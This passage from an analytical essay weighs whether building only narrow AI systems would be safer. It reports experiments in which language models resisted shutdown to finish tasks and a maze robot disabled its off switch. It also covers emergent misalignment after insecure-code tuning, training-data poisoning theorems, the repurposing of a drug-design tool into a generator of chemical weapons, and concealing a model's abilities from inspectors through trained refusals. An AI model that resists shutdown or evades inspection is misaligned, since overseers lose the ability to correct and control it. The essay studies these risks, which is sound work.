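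Instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown should take priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad finds the original results unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He hesitates to read them as strong evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. That caution is reasonable, but the robot in the maze is also just finishing its task. The more important difference is that a language model's breadth lets people correct it by explaining what they want, while a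 maze robot can't understand instructions and would need a new reward.

A general model tuned for one job can also change in unrelated ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions that had nothing to do with code, while the original model never did. The broad change didn't appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as about code.

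This result is evidence against treating a tuned general model as a narrow system. The narrow training data changed a model that already had broad knowledge of people and their motives. A small program trained only on code would not have produced opinions on other subjects for the training to change. The experiment is weaker evidence about instrumental reasoning, because a model can give a hostile answer in a conversation without making a plan.

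None of these experiments shows that a narrow agent would behave better, because they tested only general models. A fair comparison would give a specialised agent the same task, tools and chance to avoid being shut down. Many specialised systems couldn't attempt the tasks, and a chess program's failure to avoid a shutdown would show only that it has no way to do so.

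## Which dangers remain when every system is narrow?

If developers built only narrow systems, some security problems would become easier to solve. A chess program, for example, can't interfere with its off switch. But a system can do harm without resisting shutdown, so other dangers would remain, and some would grow as people connected the systems to one another.

### What narrowness improves

Engineers manage complicated software by dividing it into modules, each with one clearly defined job. They can then test a module, or sometimes prove that it works, without understanding the rest of the software. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only this, experts have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all complex modern software relies on it.

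A defined job also makes clear what access a module needs. A model that looks for cancer in scans needs the scan and a computer to run on, but no internet connection, webcam or other files. Withholding that extra access limits the damage if somebody hacks the model. Different teams can write interchangeable versions of a module, so that the system keeps working when one version fails.

These arguments rest on long experience with ordinary software, and no theorem guarantees that they carry over to AI. They also depend on keeping a system's services and access narrow, not its knowledge. An insurer that sorts claims with a tuned general model could get some of the same protection by running it without an internet connection.

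Theorems support the claim that large models trained on mixed data are harder to protect. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) proves one about poisoning, in which somebody slips misleading examples into the training data. The argument also works for single numbers. Suppose ten people each report a number between −1 and 1, and one of them is lying. Nine report −1 and the tenth reports 1. If the tenth is the liar, the honest average is −1. If the liar is one of the nine, the honest average is about −0.78. A program estimating the honest average gets the same ten reports in both cases, so whatever it answers, it will be off by at least 0.11 in one of them. If honest people always gave nearly the same number, the program could tell that the person who reported 1 was lying.

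In training, each person's data affect every parameter of the model, so each report is a list with one number per parameter. According to the paper, if one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters, no method can guarantee a squared distance from the honest average of less than about a million. Spread evenly, that is an error of only about 0.001 per parameter, while honest reports vary by about 1. But attackers would try to concentrate the error where it did the most damage.

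Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, ties the danger more directly to size, for two simple kinds of model that predict from a weighted sum of features (linear and logistic regression). With H honest examples, P poisoned ones and D parameters, poisoners can make any model they choose a resting point for training if

D ≥ 169 H²/P²,

even when the developer uses either of two leading defences. With one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones, this takes about 1.7 million parameters. As D grows, honest examples pull in increasingly unrelated directions and largely cancel out. Their combined pull is at most about 13H/√D, while the poisoned examples can hold the model in place against a pull of P. Setting the two equal gives the formula. Hoang's main proof assumes a great many honest examples, spread evenly in all directions, and doesn't cover neural networks.

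Privacy is also harder to protect in larger models. Differential privacy adds noise to hide each person's data. Under the 2022 paper's assumptions, this noise ruins accuracy in the worst case unless the data covers far more people than the model has parameters. No company has enough users to meet that condition for a model with a trillion parameters.

These theorems concern size and mixed data, not the number of services a system offers. A very large recommender that learns from strangers' clicks has both weaknesses, even though it offers a single service. Poisoning is much easier to resist when most contributors are honest and each supplies plenty of data of the same kind, so a narrow system is easier to protect if its training data are also narrow.

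El-Mhamdi and colleagues also concede that many narrow services are hard to specify. Modern programming languages let a developer write down what a module must do and check it before release, but this is hard to do for learned systems. Some tasks are too complicated to specify easily, and a formal definition of a good translation might take more than a million lines of code. On other tasks, such as removing hate speech, people disagree about the right answer. In such cases El-Mhamdi and colleagues would specify who decides and how, as constitutions do for criminal punishment. That may make a system's rules more legitimate, but it doesn't let anyone prove that the system follows them.

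### Harmful uses

Even a fully specified tool can serve a bad purpose. Before a security conference in 2021, the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tested whether its software for designing medicines could propose poisons instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 substances, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the company published the result as a warning in 2022. The experiment shows how easily people can redirect a program that has no goals of its own and no information about people. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, stresses that nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the predicted toxicity of the new ones is unconfirmed.

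Biology has many such programs, which Smith, Rose and colleagues describe as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises an assessment of 57 leading ones. The assessors rated 13 of them "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they need a closer look. Several of the Red tools can, for example, predict which mutations might help a pandemic virus evade immunity.

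Most of these tools are hard to use without training, and general AI is lowering that barrier. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents built on language models can already take the first steps in using them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining agents with these tools may create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone, and that agents may get around safeguards inside individual tools. If every system were narrow, fewer people could misuse the tools, but a hostile expert would lose much less capability than a novice would. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that such an expert needs only a model that is powerful in biology.

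Governments and companies could also misuse narrow systems that work exactly as intended. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has analysed what could go wrong even if AI never became general or agentic, while warning that the analysis is very speculative. One of Ngo's main concerns is that a small group could hold power indefinitely, with one immortal dictator ruling the world in the most extreme case. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and police everybody else, and those people can refuse. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people in a country of 16 million. With narrow systems that recognise faces, transcribe calls and flag messages, a far smaller staff could watch as many citizens.

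Ngo also thinks narrow AI may be unusually well suited to manipulating people. Developers can collect detailed feedback from huge numbers of people, and the data stay useful because human psychology changes slowly. Influencing one person also depends little on the rest of the world. Ngo expects quick action against systems that target particular politicians, because the victims would be powerful. Mass propaganda would affect each person less but be harder to stop. Like the subscription-renewal system, both kinds of system would be narrow only in their task.

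Ngo also lists the mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer and a higher risk of war between great powers, for instance if AI made it possible to destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it could retaliate. Ngo is less worried that a bug in one central AI system could bring down something like an electricity grid, because the problem is predictable and people already distrust AI. That is reasonable for a single system, but failures that arise from interactions between systems are harder to predict.

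### Fast systems that react to one another

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Regulators traced much of this "flash crash" to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of US shares. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Because volume had risen, the selling program sold faster.

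An automatic rule then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. By then the disturbance had spread to individual shares, some of which traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Prosecutors later also blamed a trader in London who placed large orders that he meant to cancel.

The crash came largely from how these programs reacted to one another. None of them needed a general world model or had to malfunction for this to happen. A very simple narrow system, the five-second pause, helped end it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose similar circuit breakers for future markets in which AI agents buy and sell services. These would range from slowing a single group of agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Such rules work best where all activity passes through one exchange that can stop it.

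Narrow programs can also cause harm together without a sudden crash. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without communicating. A regulator who inspected only one of these programs might find no sign of an agreement.

### When the surroundings change

The selling program relied on trading volume as a sign of demand, which it usually is. It kept running when volume no longer reflected demand, because it could not distinguish real buyers from programs trading contracts with each other.

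A narrow system can make this mistake for years. Suppose a shop's papaya sorter has learned that green papayas are unripe, and the shop switches to a variety that stays green when ripe. Each new papaya looks like many the sorter has already processed. A monitor might detect that 90% of papayas are now green instead of 30%, but the same change could occur if the farmer had picked the old variety too early, and then the sorter would still be right. An employee could find out which happened by reading the delivery note, but the sorter has no information about varieties, farmers or deliveries.

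People can make up for this by checking results. If the sorter used to be wrong 5% of the time and is now wrong 60% of the time, tasting ten papayas is usually enough to detect the change. There is about a 95% chance that at least four of the ten predictions will be wrong, compared with one in a thousand before the change. Checking a system that predicts which patients will develop cancer is much slower, because it may take years to find out who does.

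El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge, citing the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, that tools adapted too closely to one setting may stop working outside it. Developers could give the system more knowledge of its surroundings, and an agent that can adapt to enough changes must have learned a causal model anyway. But the system would then lose some of the ignorance that was supposed to make it safe.

### Many reliable parts, one less reliable whole

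A society that relied on narrow systems would have to connect many of them to do large jobs, and small error rates add up. If each of n components fails with probability at most p, the chance that at least one fails is at most np (the union bound). With 200 components that are each right 99.9% of the time, np is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, so the bound guarantees only an 80% chance that all of them are right.

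Suppose a system has 200 components, each right on 99.9% of jobs, and all of them must be right for the system to be right. In the worst case, no two components ever fail on the same job, and the system is right only 80% of the time. Independent failures are hardly better, since 0.999^200 is about 82%. The system would be right 99.9% of the time if all the components failed on exactly the same jobs, but nobody can count on that.

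To guarantee 99.9% reliability for the whole system, each component may fail only five times in a million. By the formula for finite hypothesis classes, this takes about 200 times as many training examples per component. Another option is to have three versions of each component vote. If they err independently, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, and the guarantee for the whole system rises to 99.94%. But versions trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. In the worst case, the majority is wrong 0.15% of the time, more often than a single version.

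General systems also accumulate errors over long tasks, but they may detect at step 40 that the result of step 12 makes no sense. A narrow component that receives a wrong price in the right format will usually just process it.

The union bound also assumes that the whole system works whenever every part meets its specification, but the flash crash shows that this isn't always true. Connecting modules also combines their access. A module that can only read private files is fairly safe, and so is one that can only send messages, but together they can leak the files. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a real example. If a language model's output goes straight into email replies, attackers can use it to spread a malicious message from inbox to inbox, even though the model itself only produces text.

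### Can narrow agents add up to a general one?

Narrow parts can in principle produce general abilities. A general assistant, like every computer program, is built from elementary operations such as adding two numbers. The circuit that adds them contains nothing specific to proteins or letters, so the assistant's generality comes from how the operations are combined.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think something similar could happen with AI agents. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task humans can routinely do. Researchers usually imagine it as a single model. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, it first appears as a network of agents, none of which is that capable alone. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and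 a fourth to analyse trends by writing code. The first agent then writes the summary.

They expect this to happen for economic reasons. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies will buy cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. Shared standards for communication between agents make this easier. General ability might build up slowly, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better way of coordinating existing agents. The network might also include people, hired for narrow tasks that the agents can't do.

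This might go unnoticed at first, because developers test individual models and no single model would have changed much. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across many fields. A network would also be harder to switch off than a single system, because operators would have to keep track of every subtask one agent had passed to another.

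Their paper argues for this hypothesis but doesn't test it, and the example offers limited support for the idea that *narrow* agents can become general together. An agent can fall short of AGI and still be very broad. The coordinator in the example has to understand a request in ordinary language, divide it into parts, judge the results and write a report. Most of the network's generality could come from that one agent.

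The practical evidence has the same limitation. In the protein-design campaigns that Shanehsazzadeh reported, general Claude models chose and ran the specialised programs. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites work by Swanson and colleagues (2025), in which language-model agents built pipelines of biological models that designed working nanobodies, a small kind of antibody. These results are good evidence that narrow tools make a general agent more capable, but they don't show what a network of narrow tools would do without one. The networks of trading and pricing programs contained only narrow systems, and their joint behaviour was surprising but nowhere near general.

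If society allowed only narrow systems, something else would have to coordinate them. A fixed program could do it, but only for jobs its programmers had foreseen. People could do it and stay in control, but it would take them time. They would be tempted to use a learned router instead, whose one task is to choose a component for each request. The more kinds of request the router handled, the more it would have to know about the world. Eventually it would have the broad knowledge that premise 2 was supposed to rule out, even though it still offered a single service.

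Even without such a router, a network can do instrumental reasoning that its parts can't. The planner that disabled the robot's off switch in the five-square maze could consist of three separate services. The first predicts where each route leads, the second calculates what that outcome is worth, and the third picks the route with the highest value. Together they send the robot to the lever, though none of them plans anything alone.

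Tomašev and colleagues see one advantage in this arrangement, since overseers can regulate messages between agents more easily than the hidden workings of a single large model. They propose permanent records of what agents do, and barriers that force sensitive requests through a monitored gateway. They admit that safety and usefulness conflict, because every connection that makes a network useful could also let it do harm. In the maze, an operator could protect the off switch by cutting the link between any two of the services, but then the robot could not plan its way to the exit.

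## Would narrow systems deliver enough, and could the restriction last?

Premise 4 contains two claims: that narrow systems give enough of the benefits of AI, and that they can compete with general ones. Narrow systems might give people most of what they want and still lose customers to general systems that cost less or do more. Companies would then keep to narrow systems only as long as laws or agreements stopped them from building general ones.

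### A service for every task

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the most detailed account of how limited systems could do everything people want. In his model, called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing an engine part, and some services develop new services.

Drexler pictures the space of all tasks as a floor and the services as tiles. Each request goes to the nearest tile. To find it, a program could turn requests and services into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar things, as the online retailer Alibaba does to match customers to products. If a request falls in a gap between tiles, a development service builds a new service, which takes time and money the first time somebody needs it.

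Drexler intends the complete set of services in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) to be as capable as any general AI, and writes that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. The claim that these services would deliver the benefits of general AI is therefore true almost by definition. The question is whether people could build and coordinate them.

Drexler also argues that limiting a system's task doesn't require limiting its knowledge, and that a translator may translate better if it knows a lot about the world. CAIS therefore supports premise 4 for systems that offer narrow services, but the safety argument also requires their knowledge to be narrow.

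An earlier proposal did try to limit knowledge. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, starts from an AI that can already improve other AI systems, and suggests using it as follows:

1. The AI makes the smallest program it can that is still able to learn a wide range of subjects. (MDL stands for minimum description length.) Facts take up space, so most of them drop out. A small learner would have no vocabulary, for example, because vocabulary is bulky and nobody can deduce the words of Chinese or English from general principles.
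2. Developers copy this learner and teach each copy a single field. One might learn the engineering of very fast aircraft without learning anything about language or politics.
3. After each job, developers restore the specialist from a saved copy, so that it doesn't accumulate information from its tasks.

This is the kind of narrowness premise 3 needs, but Drexler admits that it can be extremely hard to judge how much a capable learner could infer from a sample of everyday knowledge. The method also begins with a powerful general system, which many advocates of narrow AI don't want anyone to build. A narrow specialist usually solves only part of a problem, so people would have to combine several, and Drexler warns that safe components can form a risky system.

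### Which specialist should do the work?

Richard Ngo doubts that services could match a unified system. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) gives the example of writing that essay, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. Ngo's impression drew on a wide range of background knowledge and kept changing during the writing. It is hard to see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay. Ngo also points out that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, combining the services into one system that can learn new tasks quickly may be more efficient.

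Even when a job divides into parts, someone has to know which parts it needs. Before 2026, a mathematician working on the unit distance problem in the plane could have consulted a specialist in algebraic number theory, but had no obvious reason to. The general model that solved the problem didn't need to consult a specialist. A service that chose which specialists to consult would, like the learned router, need broad knowledge of the world, and Ngo warns that it may be dangerous if it has goals of its own.

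Small, unusual tasks are also a problem for narrow systems. People ask general assistants to fix a formula in a club's accounts or explain a letter from a landlord. Each request may be worth little and never recur in the same form, so nobody would build a narrow system for it. A broad "office help" service could cover these requests, but it would effectively be a general assistant.

### Tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman capability. He says people should instead build "Tool AI", in which at least one of the three is missing or firmly controlled. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that only answers questions may be general but passive. People could also combine several tools, as long as they could follow how the parts worked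 together.

Aguirre claims that such tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". Physics and medicine already have talented researchers, so AI can give them better instruments instead of replacing them. Aguirre accepts that some cures would take longer and considers this a real drawback, but argues that people can wait for the remaining benefits until somebody finds a safe way to obtain them. The strength of this argument depends on how long the wait is, because people who died in the meantime would not get the cures.

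Tool AI might well deliver most of what people want, but that wouldn't show that systems with narrow knowledge could, because Tool AI covers a much larger set of systems. Aguirre would allow general systems at or below human level, and suggests that today's can already coordinate much of the work. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation, which are general, could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. Even a self-driving car, Aguirre notes, needs extensive knowledge of the real world to be reliable enough.

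Narrow systems are clearly enough for some purposes. A system that checks medical scans doesn't need to write poetry, and neither protein structure prediction nor weather forecasting has needed a general assistant. But narrow systems would leave out much of the help people now get with unpredictable requests, and many recent results in mathematics.

### Why tools might become agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that restricting AI to tools, which only supply information and leave people to decide what to do with it, would be unstable because agents are more useful and better at learning.

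The first reason is that people are slow. Suppose a program takes an hour to analyse a problem and a person takes another hour to check the result. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, the job still takes just over an hour. Removing the person cuts it to 36 seconds. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

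Ngo makes a similar point about companies. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, shareholders have little reason to keep the executive. Drexler disagrees, and sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI.

Branwen's other reason is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. If the 1,023 papayas are ranked by softness, a learner that chooses which ones to taste can halve the range each time and find the threshold between tasty and bad in 10 tastings. A learner that gets papayas in random order must taste the two on either side of the threshold to find it, which takes about 680 tastings on average.

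That is a large advantage, but choosing papayas is a very limited kind of agency. A program can select its own training examples without being able to send emails or spend money. Branwen also argues that an agent can never be worse than a tool, since it can always choose just to answer questions. This holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, and it may do damage while learning.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another route from tool to agent. A user may ask a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

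Branwen's argument gives good reason to expect more autonomy, but not more breadth. Chess programs and trading programs are agents with narrow knowledge, and both replaced people successfully. Competition could therefore produce a world of narrow agents. These agents would still be able to reason instrumentally within their domains, like the robot that disabled its off switch.

### When does sharing cost less?

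A simple cost model shows when breadth pays. Suppose a general system costs F to train and a further a to adapt to each task, while a separate specialist costs f per task. For N tasks, the general system costs F + aN and the specialists cost fN. The general system is cheaper when

N > F / (f − a).

With F = 1,000, f = 20 and a = 1, this comes to 1,000/19, or about 52.6. Specialists are cheaper for up to 52 tasks, and the general system is cheaper from 53. The threshold moves when costs change:

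| Change | F | f | a | General system is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 53 tasks |
| General training costs half as much | 500 | 20 | 1 | 27 tasks |
| All training and adaptation cost half as much | 500 | 10 | 0.5 | 53 tasks |
| The general system costs 10 more per task to run | 1,000 | 20 | 11 | 112 tasks |
| Security and insurance for the general system cost 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 1 | 106 tasks |
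| Each specialist needs a safety approval costing 10 | 1,000 | 30 | 1 | 35 tasks |

Cheaper computing gives neither narrow nor general systems an advantage if it lowers every cost in proportion. Liability and security can favour either. One general system may be a bigger target for hackers and a bigger legal risk, but fifty specialist systems need fifty sets of tests. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) suggests that safety is arguably easier to manage in small models built for a single domain, which would keep the cost of each approval down.

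Running costs matter most. If the general system costs at least 19 more per task to run, f − a is zero or negative, and specialists are cheaper for any number of tasks.

In the model, many small tasks can also make a general system worth building even when specialists are cheaper for all the large ones. Suppose there are 40 tasks worth 100 each and 1,000 tasks worth 5 each. A specialist costs 20, so companies would build specialists only for the 40 large tasks, for a net gain of 3,200. A general system would gain only 2,960 from the large tasks, but it could also do the small ones at a cost of 1 each, which would bring its total net gain to 6,960.

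*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that the report missed the importance of sharing one general model across tasks. In its hypothetical example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The two approaches cost the same for one task, and sharing is cheaper from the second. Real costs may be very different. But a company that can download a general model for free doesn't pay to build it, so sharing is cheaper from the first task if adapting the model costs less than building a specialist.

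### What companies build

The same essay expects companies to specialise their models after training because general models cost more to run. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) supports this by comparing a small specialised model with OpenAI's GPT-4o at about 10,000 queries a day. The small model would cost $8,400 a year, or roughly a quarter of a cent per query, while GPT-4o would cost about $2.19 million, or 60 cents per query. GPT-4o is an old model and prices change quickly, so the exact ratio is a poor guide to 2026, but the comparison shows how much a company can save on a task it repeats millions of times.

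In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues argue more broadly that software agents mostly make simple, repetitive requests, which developers can train a small model to handle. As *Exstill* (2026) reports, they estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the requests that three agent programs send to large models. The rest would still go to a large model, so even on these estimates a company would need both.

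The specialised models in this research often start out as general models. *Decision Model Factory* (2026) describes a system for answering questions that have a fixed set of possible answers. One of its specialised models uses about 4 billion parameters at a time, yet does better on Japanese decision tasks than an unspecialised model with 31 billion. Its developers built it on a general model, so it may still have general abilities even though its job is narrow.

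Mistakes cost money too, so a model's price isn't the only consideration. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes choosing the model that performs best in its domain per unit of energy and money, and argues that most applications don't need maximal generality. That ratio alone would favour a model half as good as another at a third of the cost, so the choice depends heavily on the paper's other requirement, that the model reach expert level.

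*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) instead puts a price on each mistake and concludes that companies should typically use the most powerful language model available. With the query costs above, a general model that made one fewer mistake per hundred queries would pay for itself if a mistake cost more than about $60. Mistakes are likely to cost that much in medical or legal advice, but not in product searches in an online shop.

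These works describe what developers can build and what it should cost, but they don't measure how companies divide their spending between specialised and general models. Judging by their findings, a mixed market is likely, with cheap specialised models for frequent, simple tasks and general models for difficult or unusual ones.

### The advantages of a single supplier

A hospital that bought fifty specialist AI systems from fifty suppliers would have to negotiate fifty contracts and make all the products work together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that economists have long used such transaction costs to explain why companies combine different activities. The incentive to combine them is strongest when a contract can't easily specify what the supplier must deliver, which is true of many AI services.

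Software also benefits from the network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it or related products. Microsoft combined its office programs into one connected service, which helped it sell its AI assistant. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that such integration gives a few companies too much power and puts many customers at risk at once. When foreign hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud email in 2023, the breach may have endangered customers well beyond the US institutions they targeted.

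*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts that only a few companies will supply the best general models, because training them costs so much. A flaw in one model could then spread to thousands of specialised products. But a restriction would also be easier to enforce, because governments would have only a few companies to supervise.

Some restriction would probably be necessary. Drexler thinks economic incentives to build general agents are weaker than people assume, but still expects somebody to build them "unless actively prevented", partly because so many people want to.

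### How could a law measure generality?

A law that treats narrow and general systems differently needs a way to distinguish them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that generates hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that, by that standard, the investment company BlackRock's trading software might be more general than any language model.

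The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that listing those tasks is not feasible. Their rough test is that a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission had earlier suggested 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), but raised the figure because the models below the new threshold were mostly research projects.

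The guidelines call computing power an imperfect proxy, and their examples show why. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech passes the test but isn't general-purpose, because it can do little else. A chess or weather model of the same size also falls outside the definition. A smaller model can still count if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

The Act allows general-purpose models but regulates them, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, and its developer must also test it for dangers and report serious incidents. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the Act restricts some specialised systems more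 than general ones, which they compare to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye specialist to operate on eyes.

Aguirre's plan would go much further. It would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10^27 operations, and the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 operations per second. Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would be liable for any harm, even if they weren't at fault. They could escape this strict liability by showing that a system was narrow, weak or passive, or that it was safe for some other reason. Even with this exemption, Aguirre would strictly regulate a narrow expert system in virology.

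This is an advocate's proposal and, unlike the AI Act, has no legal force. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a stricter plan that would put all frontier AI development under a single international body, but he expects it to need even more political will. The caps would also need regular tightening. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at the same rate, a cap of 10^27 operations would, after five years, allow performance that takes about 10^29 operations today.

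### A general model behind a narrow service

If a law classified AI systems by how many services they offer, the insurer's claims sorter would count as narrow, even though it runs on a large general model and the supplier could add other services by changing a few settings. The AI Act avoids this by applying its definition "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as on the market even if its developer has built it into another product, or uses it only internally for a process essential to a service for others.

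The insurer would usually not take on the duties of a general-purpose developer. A company that modifies a model takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is more than 3 × 10^24, far more than ordinary tuning uses. The original developer remains responsible, which makes sense if the aim is to supervise whoever created the broad abilities.

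It is less clear how the Act treats a general model that a company uses only to train a specialist model, which it then sells. The Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A court might decide that the general model was essential to the service, or that it was a research tool. A treaty meant to prevent general systems from existing would have to settle this, or companies could keep building them privately to make narrow products.

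Inspectors would also need a way to test whether a model is narrow. Suppose they have a list of 10,000 unrelated tasks and test the model on 100 of them at random. If the model can do 5% of the tasks on the list, they have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one of those. Broad ability is therefore fairly easy to detect, but the chance of finding a single dangerous ability on the list is only 1%.

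Even the first result assumes that the model will attempt every task. A developer can train a general model to refuse anything except insurance claims, and an inspector who tried other tasks as a customer would see only refusals. To find out what the model could do without that restriction, inspectors would need access to its weights and permission to retrain it.
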